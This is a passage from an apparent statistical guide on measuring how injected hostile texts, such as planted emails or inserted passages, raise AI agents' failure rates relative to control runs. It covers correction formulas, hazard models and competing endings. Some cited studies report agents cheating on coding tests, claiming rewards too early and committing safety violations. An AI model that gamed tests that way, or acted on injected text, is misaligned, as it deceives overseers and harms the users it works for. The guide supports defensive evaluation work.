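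The remedy, as recommended earlier, is to run the controls alongside the treated runs. *Comparison of the variability in mortality data generated by CDC bottle bioassay* corrected each mosquito test with the control bottle from the same period. An evaluator can do the same by dividing the work into blocks, such as days, with treated and control runs of the same tasks in each.

With many treatments, there may not be time to run all of them in every block. Finney describes an experiment by Moore and Bliss, who tested seven insecticides on aphids over seven days, three per day. They arranged the days so that each insecticide appeared three times and shared a day with each of the others exactly once. Every pair could then be compared within a single day. For seven hostile texts, labelled A to G, the schedule would be:

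| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | A, B, C | A, D, E | A, F, G | B, D, F | B, E, G | C, D, G | C, E, F |

Each day also needs its own control runs, because the corrected rate depends on that day's background.

### Estimating the background and the effect together

Abbott's and Schneider-Orelli's formulas take the background rate from the control runs alone. When an experiment includes treatments of several strengths, the treated runs also contain information about the background rate. For example, if one hostile email produces fewer failures than no emails, the rate measured in the control runs is probably higher than the true background rate.

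A joint model uses this information. It describes the failure rate at every strength, or dose, with one equation:

*P*(dose) = *c* + (1 − *c*) *F*(dose).

Here *c* is the background rate and *F*(dose) is the share of runs that the treatment would ruin by itself at that dose, assuming independent action. *F* is usually an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1. The logistic version is

*F*(dose) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b* log dose)),

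where *a* sets the position of the curve and *b* its steepness. The computer looks for the values of *c*, *a* and *b* that make all the observed counts most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. The control runs enter as dose zero, where *F* is 0.

In this invented example, the evaluator has only 20 control runs, and 7 of them fail:

| Hostile emails | Failures | Corrected with the control rate of 35% | Estimated with the joint model |
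|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 100 | −20% | 1% |
| 2 | 24 of 100 | −17% | 4% |
| 5 | 45 of 100 | 15% | 27% |
| 10 | 75 of 100 | 62% | 68% |

The joint model estimates a background failure rate of about 23%, compared with 35% in the 20 control runs. The runs with one or two emails fail at nearly the same low rate, which suggests that so few emails have very little effect and that the control runs failed unusually often by chance. Using the lower background rate nearly doubles the estimated effect of five emails.

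Finney published the correct weights for data of this kind in 1944, and a later edition of *Probit Analysis* sets out the full method. Finney considers a simpler calculation good enough when the background rate is below about 20%, and recommends the full method when the background rate is high, there are few controls, or the results are irregular. The simpler calculation must still keep negative corrected values so that those observations have their proper influence on the curve.

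A high background death rate makes weak doses much less informative about the dose-response curve. With a background of 59%, a dose that would kill 88% of insects by itself has 38% of the weight it would have with no background deaths. A dose that would kill 12% has only 7%. An evaluator therefore needs strong doses to measure the treatment, though weak ones help to estimate the background.

The gain from a joint model depends on the doses. In Finney's worked example, 21 of 129 untreated grain beetles were affected, or 16.3%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. Fitting the background together with the curves for two plant poisons gave 17.0%, with a standard error of 3.15 points. The improvement was small because nearly all the doses were strong. The comparison between the poisons changed more importantly. The standard error of their relative strength, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.052, compared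 with 0.042 in an earlier analysis that didn't allow properly for the background.

Hoekstra adds that the meaning of the curve depends on what caused the background deaths. If they are natural, the curve describes the animals that would have survived without the poison, and this doesn't require assuming independence. If the experiment itself killed some animals, such as by rough handling, applying the curve to normal conditions requires assuming that those animals weren't also the most sensitive to the poison. For AI agents, drift that will also occur in ordinary use corresponds to natural deaths, and failures caused by a faulty harness correspond to deaths from rough handling.

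*A Bayesian approach to the analysis of dose–response data* (Caprio, Malaquias and Reisig, 2024; in a 2025 issue of the *Journal of Economic Entomology*) compares a joint model with Abbott's correction on 200 simulated datasets from insect tests. The joint model scored better on 196 of them by WAIC, a measure of how well a model should predict new data. The researchers conclude that the treated insects provide considerable information about natural survival, and that Abbott's correction discards part of it.

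The count of 196 measures how consistently the joint model won, but not how much more accurate its estimates were. WAIC scores are strictly comparable only between models of the same data, and correcting the counts before fitting changes the data. The reason Caprio and colleagues give is therefore stronger support for a joint model than the number of wins.

### Adding variation between batches

The basic equation assumes that every run at a given dose has the same chance of failing. Real counts often vary more than this assumption allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Agent runs fall naturally into batches by task and by day. An analysis that ignores differences between batches will understate the uncertainty, for the same reason that repeated runs of one task need clustered standard errors.

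In *Bioassays with natural mortality*, a 2011 conference paper, Urbano, Hinde and Demétrio added a random effect for this variation. They analysed an experiment that put 30 moth larvae on each potato and treated the potatoes with different concentrations of a virus, except for nine that received none. The random effect let the virus work better in some batches than in others at the same dose. The estimated background death rate was 32%.

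They compared the models with AIC, a score that rewards a good fit, penalises extra terms, and is better when lower. With a logistic curve, the results were:

| Model | AIC | Dose that kills half (log₁₀) |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 430.7 | 1.97 |
| Background only | 400.3 | 4.73 |
| Background and variation between batches | 363.2 | 4.57 |

Ignoring the background made the virus look about 400 times as potent as it did under the best model. Leaving out the variation between batches made it look only about a third weaker.

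The estimated background can also partly reflect the shape of the assumed curve. When Urbano and colleagues used a different S-shaped curve, the complementary log-log, the model with no background scored 374.5, better than either model with one. The logistic model with both terms was still the best of the six. An evaluator should fit at least two curves and report each result if they disagree.

Caprio and colleagues also tested a term for overdispersion. It improved the WAIC score in all 200 simulated datasets when there was a lot of extra variation, and the models with and without it did equally well when there was little. Including the term therefore seems to do little harm when it is unnecessary. They used the model on ten populations of the crop pest *Helicoverpa zea* and found strong evidence that susceptibility to a toxin differed between populations in 26 of the 45 pairs.

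Software for insect tests can handle some of this variation. *BioRssay*, a package for the statistical language R, estimates Abbott's correction by maximum likelihood and allows death rates to differ between replicates. Its documentation advises caution when the differences are large.

For agents, variation in the background is at least as important as variation in the effect. A suitable model gives each task its own background rate and its own susceptibility:

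*P*ᵢ(dose) = *c*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) *F*ᵢ(dose).

Both *c*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ can vary around a typical value, and they can be correlated, for example if the text works better on tasks with more drift. The evaluator can add terms for the date and model version in the same way. After estimating *c*ᵢ and *F*ᵢ for every task, the evaluator can calculate the pooled average, the plain average, or an average for any other mixture of tasks.

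Because *F* can't be negative, the model can't represent a treatment that prevents failures, and its estimates will tend to be slightly above zero when there is no true effect. This bias is a milder form of the error caused by setting negative results to zero, because the model applies the limit to one set of curves instead of to each task's noisy result. The evaluator should still check the net differences for signs of a protective effect before fitting the model.

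### The data an agent evaluation needs

An ordinary evaluation with one treatment and one control arm can't support the full model. A single dose doesn't reveal the shape of a curve, and it says nothing about the background that the controls don't. The evaluator can still fit a hierarchical model with one treated and one control rate per task. To fit the full model, the evaluation needs:

- **Control runs of every task**, in every time block and for every model version. Treated runs can sharpen the estimate of the background, but can't replace the controls.
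- **Several doses on a meaningful scale**, such as one, two, five and ten copies of a hostile email. Different texts aren't doses of one treatment, even if one seems more forceful.
- **At least two doses with mixed results.** Hoekstra gives an example with earthworms, in which three doses killed none, the next killed 26 of 30, and the strongest killed all. The usual methods break down on such data, because an infinitely steep curve fits best, and some programs report a result without a warning.
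- **Repeated runs of each task at each dose.** With one run per combination, the evaluator can't separate differences between tasks from chance.
- **Enough tasks to estimate the spread between them.** The biology trial managed with five, but it used mild prior assumptions to keep the estimates within a plausible range.

A design with 40 tasks, four doses plus a control, and five runs of each combination takes 1,000 runs. A short pilot can show which doses give mixed results before the evaluator runs the rest.

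The results file should have one row per run, not one per task or arm. Each row needs the task, dose, starting state, date, model version, harness, horizon and outcome, including crashes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) groups tasks into scenarios, and failure rates can differ at that level too. The scenario is easy to record, and the evaluator can't recover any of these details later from a table of totals.

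## Correcting for failures that accumulate during a long run

A results file with one row per run may record whether the agent failed but not when. Timing matters in a long run because either background drift or the treatment can cause a failure at each additional step, so the corrected rate depends on the step at which the evaluator stops counting failures.

### Hazards and the horizon

A hazard is the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed already. Write *b*ₜ for the background hazard at step *t*, and *a*ₜ for the hazard the treatment would produce alone. A control run gets through the step with probability 1 − *b*ₜ. If the two hazards are independent, a treated run gets through with probability (1 − *b*ₜ)(1 − *a*ₜ). Multiplying these probabilities over every step up to the horizon gives

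treated survival = control survival × Π(1 − *a*ₜ),

and therefore

1 − treated survival / control survival = 1 − Π(1 − *a*ₜ).

The left side is Abbott's formula, and the right side is the treatment-alone rate for that horizon. This result holds even if the hazards rise or fall during the run.

Cancer statisticians use the same ratio. Lambert, Dickman and Rutherford (2015), in *Comparison of different approaches to estimating age standardized net survival*, describe dividing patients' survival by the survival expected of similar people without cancer. The result can be read as survival in a world where only cancer kills if two assumptions hold, both of which Abbott's formula also needs. Deaths from cancer must be independent of deaths from other causes, and the comparison group must have the same risk of dying from other causes as the patients. An evaluator's control runs match the treated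 runs more closely than a national life table matches cancer patients, but the independence assumption is no more likely to hold.

Suppose drift has a hazard of 1% per step and a hostile text adds an independent hazard of 0.5% per step. (The table calculates differences before rounding.)

| Steps | Control runs failed | Treated runs failed | Net difference | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
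| 10 | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 5% |
| 50 | 39% | 53% | 13 points | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 78% | 14 points | 39% |
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 8 points | 63% |

The agent and the text are the same in every row, but both figures change with the number of steps and can't be interpreted without it. The net difference is 13 points at 50 steps and 8 points at 200, while the corrected rate rises from 22% to 63%. The net difference peaks at around step 80 and then shrinks, because drift leaves fewer and fewer runs that the text could cause to fail.

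Longer runs can make the corrected failure rate less precise. With 100 runs per arm, its standard error is about 10 percentage points at 50 steps and 19 at 200.

Failure rates also depend on length in real evaluations. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents against an adaptive attacker in conversations of up to four turns, then repeated the scenarios with up to ten. In the category for instability over long tasks, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. In the other 14 categories combined, it rose from 30.9% to 35.5%. These rates come from treated runs and aren't corrected for background failures, which may also increase with length, so an evaluator needs control runs at both lengths.

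### Predicting a result at another horizon

An evaluator could convert a result from one horizon to another if the hazards were constant, but the evidence on agents gives little support for relying on that assumption. Under constant hazards, a corrected rate of 22% at 50 steps would imply a treatment hazard of 0.5% per step and a corrected rate of 63% at 200 steps.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested a constant hazard rate as a starting assumption, which means that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Gus Hamilton then found that falling hazard rates fitted every model's results better. In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* abandoned the constant rate in favour of one that falls during a task.

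*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such success curves can't establish whether an agent's hazard falls during a task. The curves plot success against how long each task takes a human, and a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, can produce a curve that looks like a falling hazard. Repeated runs of the same task provide extra information because they show how much tasks of one length differ. Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, and found no evidence of falling hazards. For the five strongest models in an older release of the data, the results suggested rising hazards, but only under assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In a newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

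In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured the per-step accuracy of nine older models on synthetic tasks. In long runs, average accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interprets as a rising hazard. A constant hazard could also produce this decline. The agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so the share of runs already in error would grow even if new errors became no more likely.

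A cleaner measurement counts only runs that haven't yet made the error. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* did this for a small model processing simple records over 400 steps. The hazard of misjudging whether a record had appeared before was 0.19% per step up to step 200 and 1.1% per step afterwards. At the later hazard, a run with no such error by step 200 has about a 90% chance of making one by step 400, compared with about one in three at the earlier hazard. The same model never lost count of the records in 8,000 steps, so different kinds of failure can have very different hazards even within one run.

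An evaluator can estimate hazards directly by dividing the failures at each step, or in each block of steps, by the number of runs still going. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) used a regression with one row per agent and step to study when agents claimed a reward too early. Each step had its own baseline, so the regression didn't assume a constant hazard. For a safety evaluation, the regression should also let the treatment's effect vary by step.

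Mixing different tasks can make these hazards misleading. Suppose half the tasks are clear and half are confusing. Drift and the text each add a hazard of 0.1% per step on clear tasks and 2% per step on confusing ones. The pooled corrected rate falls from 21% at 50 steps to 19% at 100, although the text keeps ruining runs of both kinds. Just after step 100, the hazard is 0.28% in the treated arm and 0.34% in the control arm, which makes the text look protective. This happens because the text has already ruined most of the confusing runs, so nearly all the treated runs still going are clear ones.

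*Estimating relative survival among people registered with cancer in England and Wales* describes the equivalent problem in cancer patients. Over a long follow-up, the pooled ratio approaches that of the group with the best background survival, usually the youngest, and can even appear to rise. The remedy is again to correct each group of similar tasks separately and then average the results. In simulations with large differences by age, Lambert and colleagues found that dividing patients into age groups left negligible bias.

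### Treatments given partway through a run

If a treatment arrives at step 100, it can't have caused the failures before then. Suppose that in the running example 20 of the 100 runs in each arm fail before the hostile text appears. The evaluator can set them aside and count from the injection point:

| | Counting from the first step | Counting from the injection |
|---|---|---|
| Treated runs failed | 67 of 100 | 47 of 80 |
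| Control runs failed | 35 of 100 | 15 of 80 |
| Net difference | 32 points | 40 points |
| Corrected rate | 49% | 49% |
| Standard error | 8.1 points | 7.3 points |
| Range for the treatment-alone rate | 32% to 67% | 40% to 59% |

The corrected rate stays the same because early failures reduce survival by the same factor in both arms. The standard error falls because chance differences in the number of early failures no longer affect the estimate. The range for the treatment-alone rate narrows as the background rate falls. The new figures describe only runs that reach the injection point.

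If the evaluator can reliably restore a run's state, the most efficient design runs the agent once up to the injection point, then continues each surviving run twice, once with the injected text and once without it. This halves the number of early steps and pairs each treated run with a control run that shares its history.

The evaluator must start counting failures at the same point in both arms. If counting starts at the injection in treated runs but at the first step in control runs, the corrected rate is 1 − (33/80)/(65/100), or 37% instead of 49%. This mistake is easy to make when the agent's actions determine when it sees the injected text, for example by opening a file. The control version should have an ordinary file in the same place, and counting in each arm should start when the agent opens that file. Dropping runs in which the agent never opens the file is safe only if the treatment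 can't affect whether the agent opens it.

Measuring the corrected rate at several steps after the injection can show whether a treatment acts once or keeps acting. Suppose an injected text ruins 30% of runs immediately and has no later effect, while drift ruins 1% of the surviving runs at each step. The corrected rate stays at 30%, but the net difference falls from 30 points to 18 after 50 steps and 4 after 200. A false memory that the agent keeps rereading would instead make the corrected rate climb.

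### Runs that end in other ways

So far every run has either failed or kept going. Real runs also end because the agent completes the task, or because it stops safely by reporting that the task is impossible or asking a human for help. Completion, safe stopping and failure are competing endings, since a run that reaches one of them can't later reach another. (The agent might fail on its next task, but that is a different run.)

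A run that exhausts its budget is censored, meaning that it hadn't failed by the time the evaluator stopped it. Counting such runs as failures inflates the failure rates in both arms, usually by different amounts. Suppose that 20 of the 35 control failures and 30 of the 67 treated failures in the running example were runs that exhausted their budget. The true failure rates within the budget are then 15% and 37%, and the corrected rate is 22/85, or 26% instead of 49%.

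Many published evaluations make this impossible to correct afterwards. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 did not separate budget exhaustion from failure, including those that never mentioned the distinction. The count rises to 90 if every partial or unclear answer is treated as not separating them. Only 20 evaluations recorded both safe stops and violations as full, separate outcomes, and none published everything needed to estimate the hazard of every ending.

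Safe stops should be counted separately because the option to stop can greatly change the failure rate. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, where giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for a human cut cheating from 54% to 9%. The option to stop also has to work. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration, and the model tried to give up seven more times. If only one arm has a working stop command, the difference in failures between the arms is partly due to the command.

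A treatment can also change how soon runs end for other reasons. With constant hazards, Bouke gives the share of runs that fail within *K* steps as

(*e*/*h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*],

where *e* is the hazard of failure and *h* is the combined hazard of all endings. Suppose control runs have a 1% hazard of failing and a 1% hazard of ending safely. A hostile text raises the failure hazard to 1.5%, but it also alarms the agent into stopping, which raises the hazard of a safe ending to 4%. By step 200, 49% of control runs have failed but only 27% of treated runs. The text makes failure more likely at every step, yet it reduces the total by ending runs early. An evaluator should therefore report both the hazard of each ending and the share of runs that reach it.

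A model that leaves out task completion can make failure look inevitable. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) modelled agents as moving between risk levels until they committed a violation, with no other way for a run to end. Its conclusion that every unsupervised agent would eventually violate safety follows from that design. In the paper's recorded runs, agents committed violations in only 3% of code-debugging runs and 4% of system-administration runs, because most runs ended before a violation occurred.

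### The Aalen-Johansen estimator

When every run has the same step limit and none breaks down, the evaluator can estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failed runs by the total. When runs stop at different steps, for example because they exhaust a token budget, the evaluator needs a method that handles both censoring and competing endings, and the standard one is the Aalen-Johansen estimator. For each step, it multiplies the estimated share of runs still going by the share of runs under observation that fail at that step, then adds up the results across steps.

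Suppose 100 runs start. By step 50, 10 have failed and 30 have ended safely, so 60% are still going. The token limit then cuts off 20 of those 60 runs, which leaves 40 under observation. Of these, 8 fail by step 100. The estimated failure rate is

10% + 60% × 8/40 = 22%.

Other ways of counting the same runs give very different answers:

| Method | Failure rate by step 100 |
|---|---|
| Count the cut-off runs as failures | 38% |
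| Count the cut-off runs as safe | 18% |
| Kaplan-Meier, with safe endings treated as censored | 28% |
| Aalen-Johansen | 22% |

The Kaplan-Meier method is the usual choice when runs can end in only one way. Here it overestimates the failure rate because it treats completed runs as if they could still fail.

*Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on 186 types of side effect in 17 clinical trials. Kaplan-Meier rates averaged about 1.2 times the Aalen-Johansen rates and were up to five times as high. The simple proportion was up to three times too low. These errors don't reliably cancel when the two arms are compared. The ratio of the arms' rates could be up to three times too high with simple proportions and up to four times too low with Kaplan-Meier.

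The estimator assumes that runs cut off before failing would have gone on to fail at the same rate as those that continue. Bouke therefore requires a limit that is fixed by the design and unrelated to what happens in the run. A step limit meets this condition, but a token limit may not, since a drifting agent might write more and reach the limit just before it fails.

The evaluator can put the two arms' Aalen-Johansen rates into Schneider-Orelli's formula. The result is again the share of otherwise safe runs that the treatment causes to fail, provided it prevents no failures in other runs. The alarming text above doesn't meet that condition. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that researchers can't test whether competing endings are independent, but that they don't need to assume independence to calculate the observed share reaching each ending.

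### Drift that reinforces itself

The product of survival probabilities at the start of this section assumes that drift has the same hazard in both arms at every step. This assumption fails if the treatment pushes an agent off course and the agent then drifts more on its own.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found evidence of this kind of carry-over in Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. Lee called a tool on-path if more than half of the successful runs on a task used it. An off-path call raised the chance that the next call would also be off-path by 22.7 percentage points, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The effect was somewhat stronger in runs that failed (24.7 points) than in runs that succeeded (20.7 points), which suggests some agents partly recovered.

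An off-path call isn't a failure, and some of the clustering may have a mundane cause, such as an agent calling the same unusual tool several times in a row. But the finding makes it hard to defend treating the hazard as constant and independent from step to step. A run's history also matters in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data. Their model predicted an agent's next risk level correctly 75.3% of the time from its current level alone, and 83.6% from its last three.

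Carry-over can make the corrected rate depend on the length of the run. Suppose an agent on course has a drift hazard of 1% per step and an agent off course has one of 3%. A hostile text puts half the runs off course at the first step and does nothing else. The corrected rate is 32% at 50 steps and 49% at 200. Both figures correctly give the share of otherwise safe runs that the text causes to fail by that step. But without drift the text would cause no failures, so the treatment-alone rate is zero. This is the synergism described earlier, acting over many steps.

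Lee proposes an experiment that could measure the carry-over. The evaluator would split a run three-quarters of the way through, let one branch continue unchanged, and return the other to the usual path. In a safety evaluation, splitting treated runs this way shortly after the text is injected would show how much of its effect depends on later drift.

The harness can also affect carry-over. Sinha and colleagues found that keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy, because the model saw fewer of its own mistakes. But Mittal found that a shortened context made success fall faster as tasks got longer. The tasks may explain the difference, since Sinha and colleagues' task didn't depend on distant turns. Both arms need the same rule for trimming the context, and the evaluator should check whether a long hostile text triggers trimming earlier in the treated arm.

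### Failures an agent can recover from

A survival model is the right one for a failure that nobody can undo. Dhodapkar and Pishori treat a violation as permanent because an agent can't unsend an email. An agent that strays from its goal or relies on a wrong number may later return to normal, so having failed by step 200 is a different outcome from failing at step 200.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* changed the model's running count of records to a wrong value at about step 100. Without reminders of the correct count, the error persisted in all 20 runs. When a reminder preceded every later message, all 20 runs recovered within two steps.

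A single reminder after the first error worked less well in another experiment, where irrelevant text before every message made the model lose count. Of 15 runs, 5 never recovered, 1 recovered briefly, 4 recovered and later relapsed, and 4 stayed correct to the end. The last run ended too soon to classify. A survival curve would not show these differences, because it would count all 15 runs as failures at the first error.

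The choice of outcome can greatly change the measured effect. If a failing agent has a 9% chance of recovering at each step, the earlier hazards of 1% for drift and 0.5% for the text leave about 10% of control runs and 14% of treated runs in a failed state after 200 steps. The corrected rate for being in a failed state at that point is about 5%, but the corrected rate for having failed at least once is still 63%. An operator worried about leaked data needs the 63% figure, while an operator who will use only the agent's final state needs the 5% figure.

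The evaluator can also report the share of steps an agent spends in a failed state, the average time to recovery, or failures that last a minimum number of steps. If the same violation can happen repeatedly, the evaluator should subtract the control count from the treated count without dividing. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) counted violations this way as agents with and without persistent memory processed the same emails in the same order. The agents with memory accumulated more violations, but the researchers caution that the curves also reflect changes in the emails over time. If riskier emails arrive later, the gap can widen even if the memory has not become more harmful.

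## Correcting outcomes scored as disagreement between two runs

All the corrections so far need a rule for deciding which runs failed. Some evaluations have no such rule, because many results would be acceptable and the evaluator only wants to know whether a hostile text changed what the agent did. The evaluator then groups the possible end states, for example by which files the agent changed or which plan it chose, and checks whether the treated run finished in a different group from its control.

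Two control runs of the same task can also finish in different groups. The rate at which this happens is the stochastic floor, which replaces the background rate here. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the action a web agent had chosen and made the model choose again. At each of the next three steps, the original and altered runs chose the same action in only 22 to 28% of pairs. An evaluator can't judge how large an effect the removal had without knowing how often two unaltered runs agree.

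### Two controls and one treated run

*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured the floor and the treatment's effect in the same experiment. It used a simple text loop without tools. GPT-4o mini was instructed to continue a short starting text naturally, and the loop added each continuation (about 600 characters) to the text for the next step. Each run lasted 30 steps. In treated runs, a passage of 20 to 400 tokens replaced the model's output at step 15. The passage came from late in another run with a different kind of starting text, so it read like something the loop might have produced.

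To compare end states, Kaplanski used an embedding model to turn the last 4,000 characters of each run into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. A standard algorithm then sorted the lists into 12 clusters. Each unit of the design has two control runs, A and B, and one treated run, Z. The floor is how often A and B end in different clusters, and the raw rate is how often A and Z do.

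The main experiment had 50 starting texts, with four controls and four treated runs per dose for each, or 1,800 runs in all. Controls disagreed with each other 34.7% of the time. The last column applies the general formula from earlier, with the floor as the background rate:

| Tokens inserted | Treated run disagrees with control | Net difference | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 points | 10% |
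| 50 | 51.0% | 16 points | 25% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 23 points | 35% |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28 points | 43% |
| 160 | 60.5% | 26 points | 40% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27 points | 42% |
| 300 | 65.5% | 31 points | 47% |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32 points | 49% |

The rates are weak evidence about current agents. The model is a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, now several generations old, and the loop had no task to complete and no rule to break. Kaplanski repeated some smaller tests on GPT-4.1 nano, which gave similar patterns, but did not measure the floor for that model. The design transfers much better, because it works for any system that an evaluator can run three times from the same start, with any grouping of end states fixed in advance.

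### Why subtraction sets an uneven threshold

Kaplanski subtracts the floor but doesn't divide by the range that remains above it. It therefore reports an effect of 32 points at 400 tokens, where the corrected rate is 49%. Both figures describe the same data, but the paper's method causes a problem when it estimates the dose that produces half of the full effect, because it uses the same 50% mark for the raw rate and the net difference.

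Even if every treated run disagreed with its control, the net difference here would be only 65.3 points, because the floor of 34.7 is subtracted from 100. A net difference of 50 points therefore requires a corrected rate of 50/65.3, or 77%. Kaplanski correctly concludes that no tested dose reached the half-effect level on the net measure, but reaching it required a corrected rate well above 50%.

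The raw rate reaches 50% at a much lower dose. Three ways of fitting the curve put that point at 36, 41 and 52 tokens, which is the basis for the headline figure of about 40 tokens. But a raw rate of 50% corresponds to a corrected rate of only 23%, or (50 − 34.7)/65.3, because much of the disagreement at that dose would have occurred without any inserted text.

A corrected rate of 50% corresponds to a raw rate of 67.4%, just above the 67.0% at the highest dose. The half-effect dose on this scale is therefore around 400 tokens or more, about ten times the headline figure. This estimate is imprecise because the curve is nearly flat there. The paper's fitted curve would put the dose at roughly 550 tokens, outside the tested range.

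A fixed threshold for the net difference is even less suitable for comparing systems. If another agent's control runs disagree 60% of the time, its net difference cannot exceed 40 points, so even a text that redirected every run would miss a 50-point threshold.

### Disagreement is not death

The corrected rate has a problem when the outcome is disagreement between two runs. A treated insect's death is scored without reference to the insects in the control dish, but whether a treated run disagrees with its control depends on where both runs end up. A run that the text has redirected may land in the control's group by chance and be scored as agreeing.

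Let θ be the share of runs that the text redirects, and let *q* now stand for the probability that a redirected run ends in A's group anyway. If runs that the text doesn't redirect disagree with A at the floor rate, then

raw rate = (1 − θ) × floor + θ × (1 − *q*),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (raw rate − floor) / (1 − *q* − floor).

When *q* is zero, this is the ordinary corrected rate. With Kaplanski's results at 400 tokens, rounded to 67% and 35%, the estimate rises quickly with *q*:

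| Chance that a redirected run matches A, *q* | Share of runs redirected, θ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49% |
| 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 33% | 100% |

If a redirected run were equally likely to end in any of the 12 clusters, *q* would be 1/12, or about 8%. Uneven clusters make chance matches more likely. If one cluster held 40% of the runs and the other eleven shared the rest equally, two unrelated runs would match 19% of the time. An evaluator can estimate *q* roughly by checking how often controls of unrelated tasks end in the same cluster. If the inserted text comes from another run, as it did here, a better estimate is probably how often that run's end state matches A's.

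Collisions also make it unclear how many runs the text leaves unaffected. The fitted curve levels off at 69% disagreement, which fits any share of unaffected runs from zero to about 47%. Kaplanski infers that the text can't affect the remaining 31% of runs, but runs that ignore the text still disagree with their controls 35% of the time. If there are no collisions, about 47% of runs are unaffected, since 0.47 × 0.65 is about 0.31. If the collision rate is 31%, the same plateau would appear even if the text redirected every run.

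In one of the paper's formulas, the response curve rises from the floor to a maximum attainable level. Setting that maximum to 1 − *q* gives the equation above, but Kaplanski doesn't use this formula to estimate the share of runs redirected.

A text can lower the rate of disagreement. Suppose an agent tidying a shared folder files documents by date in 80% of untreated runs and by client in 20%. Two control runs then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If a text makes the agent file by date every time, the treated run disagrees with its control only when the control filed by client, which is 20% of the time. The corrected rate is (20 − 32)/68, or −18%, even though the text determined the result of every treated run. With *q* at 80%, the collision formula gives −12/−12, or 100%.

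The ordinary formula works in the same folder if the text makes runs do something that controls never do, such as deleting the folder. Suppose the text makes half of the runs delete the folder and doesn't affect the other half. The treated run then disagrees with its control 66% of the time, and the formula correctly gives (66 − 32)/68 = 50%.

Disagreement also doesn't measure harm. Two runs can disagree because one files by date and the other by client, which may both be fine, or because one deletes the folder, which is not. Counting failures is better whenever the evaluator can tell a failure from a safe run, because scoring by disagreement discards that information.

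In the running example, 67% of treated runs and 35% of controls failed. If runs are independent and tasks equally hard, one of two controls fails and the other doesn't in 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 45.5% of pairs. A treated run and a control differ in 0.67 × 0.65 + 0.33 × 0.35 = 55.1% of pairs. The ordinary formula turns these disagreement rates into a corrected rate of 18% instead of 49%. This is too low because a run the text has ruined still matches its control whenever the control failed too, so *q* is 35%. With that value, the collision formula gives 49%.

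### Matching the floor to the comparison

The floor has to measure the same kind of disagreement as the raw rate, but Kaplanski defines the raw rate in two ways. In the formal framework, it is how often a treated run ends in a different cluster from the one it was in just before the injection. In the step-by-step algorithm and the results section, it is how often the treated run ends in a different cluster from control A.

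The 34.7% floor compares the end states of two runs, so it can correct only the comparison with control A, which does the same. Comparing a run with its own earlier state requires a different background rate, which is how often an untreated run changes cluster between step 14 and the end. That rate could be higher or lower than 34.7%. The reported results seem to use the comparison with A throughout, so the table above is probably sound, but someone who followed the formal definition would subtract the wrong number.

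In an earlier pilot from the same paper, Kaplanski inserted neutral encyclopedia-style text on an unrelated subject. The treated runs disagreed with their controls only 22 to 26% of the time, well below the floor of 34.7%. This is puzzling because at 24%, the corrected rate would be −16%, as if irrelevant text made the loop more predictable.

The floor comes from the main experiment, though, and the neutral runs come from the pilot. Several things could explain the gap:

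- **Different clusters.** If the clustering algorithm drew its boundaries afresh for the pilot, the same two texts might share a cluster in one experiment and not in the other.
- **Chance.** The pilot had only 50 runs per condition. At that size, 24% is about 1.6 standard errors below the floor, and if all the doses used the same controls, an unusual set of controls would lower all of them together.
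- **Shared randomness.** If a treated run shares a random seed with control A but control B doesn't, even an inert text will produce less disagreement than the floor.
- **A real effect.** Neutral text might draw runs towards a common end state, like the text that makes the agent always file by date.

The pilot's floor would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. It gives a control rate of 0% for every loop it tested, which suggests that Kaplanski compared each control with itself. Subtracting that zero would make neutral text appear to have an effect of 24 points, while subtracting 34.7 would make it appear protective. The pilot had two runs per condition for each of 25 starting texts, so 25 pairs of controls should be available. They would provide a floor from the same experiment, though with a standard error of nine or ten points.

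The missing floor matters more for the loops in which each output replaces the previous text instead of adding to it. In these loops, an inserted passage replaces all the earlier text, so disagreement with the control is nearly automatic, as Kaplanski points out. It occurred in 90 to 98% of treated runs at doses of 80 and 200 tokens. The rate fell to between 12 and 32% when the model received the passage for one step but the loop kept the model's own output.

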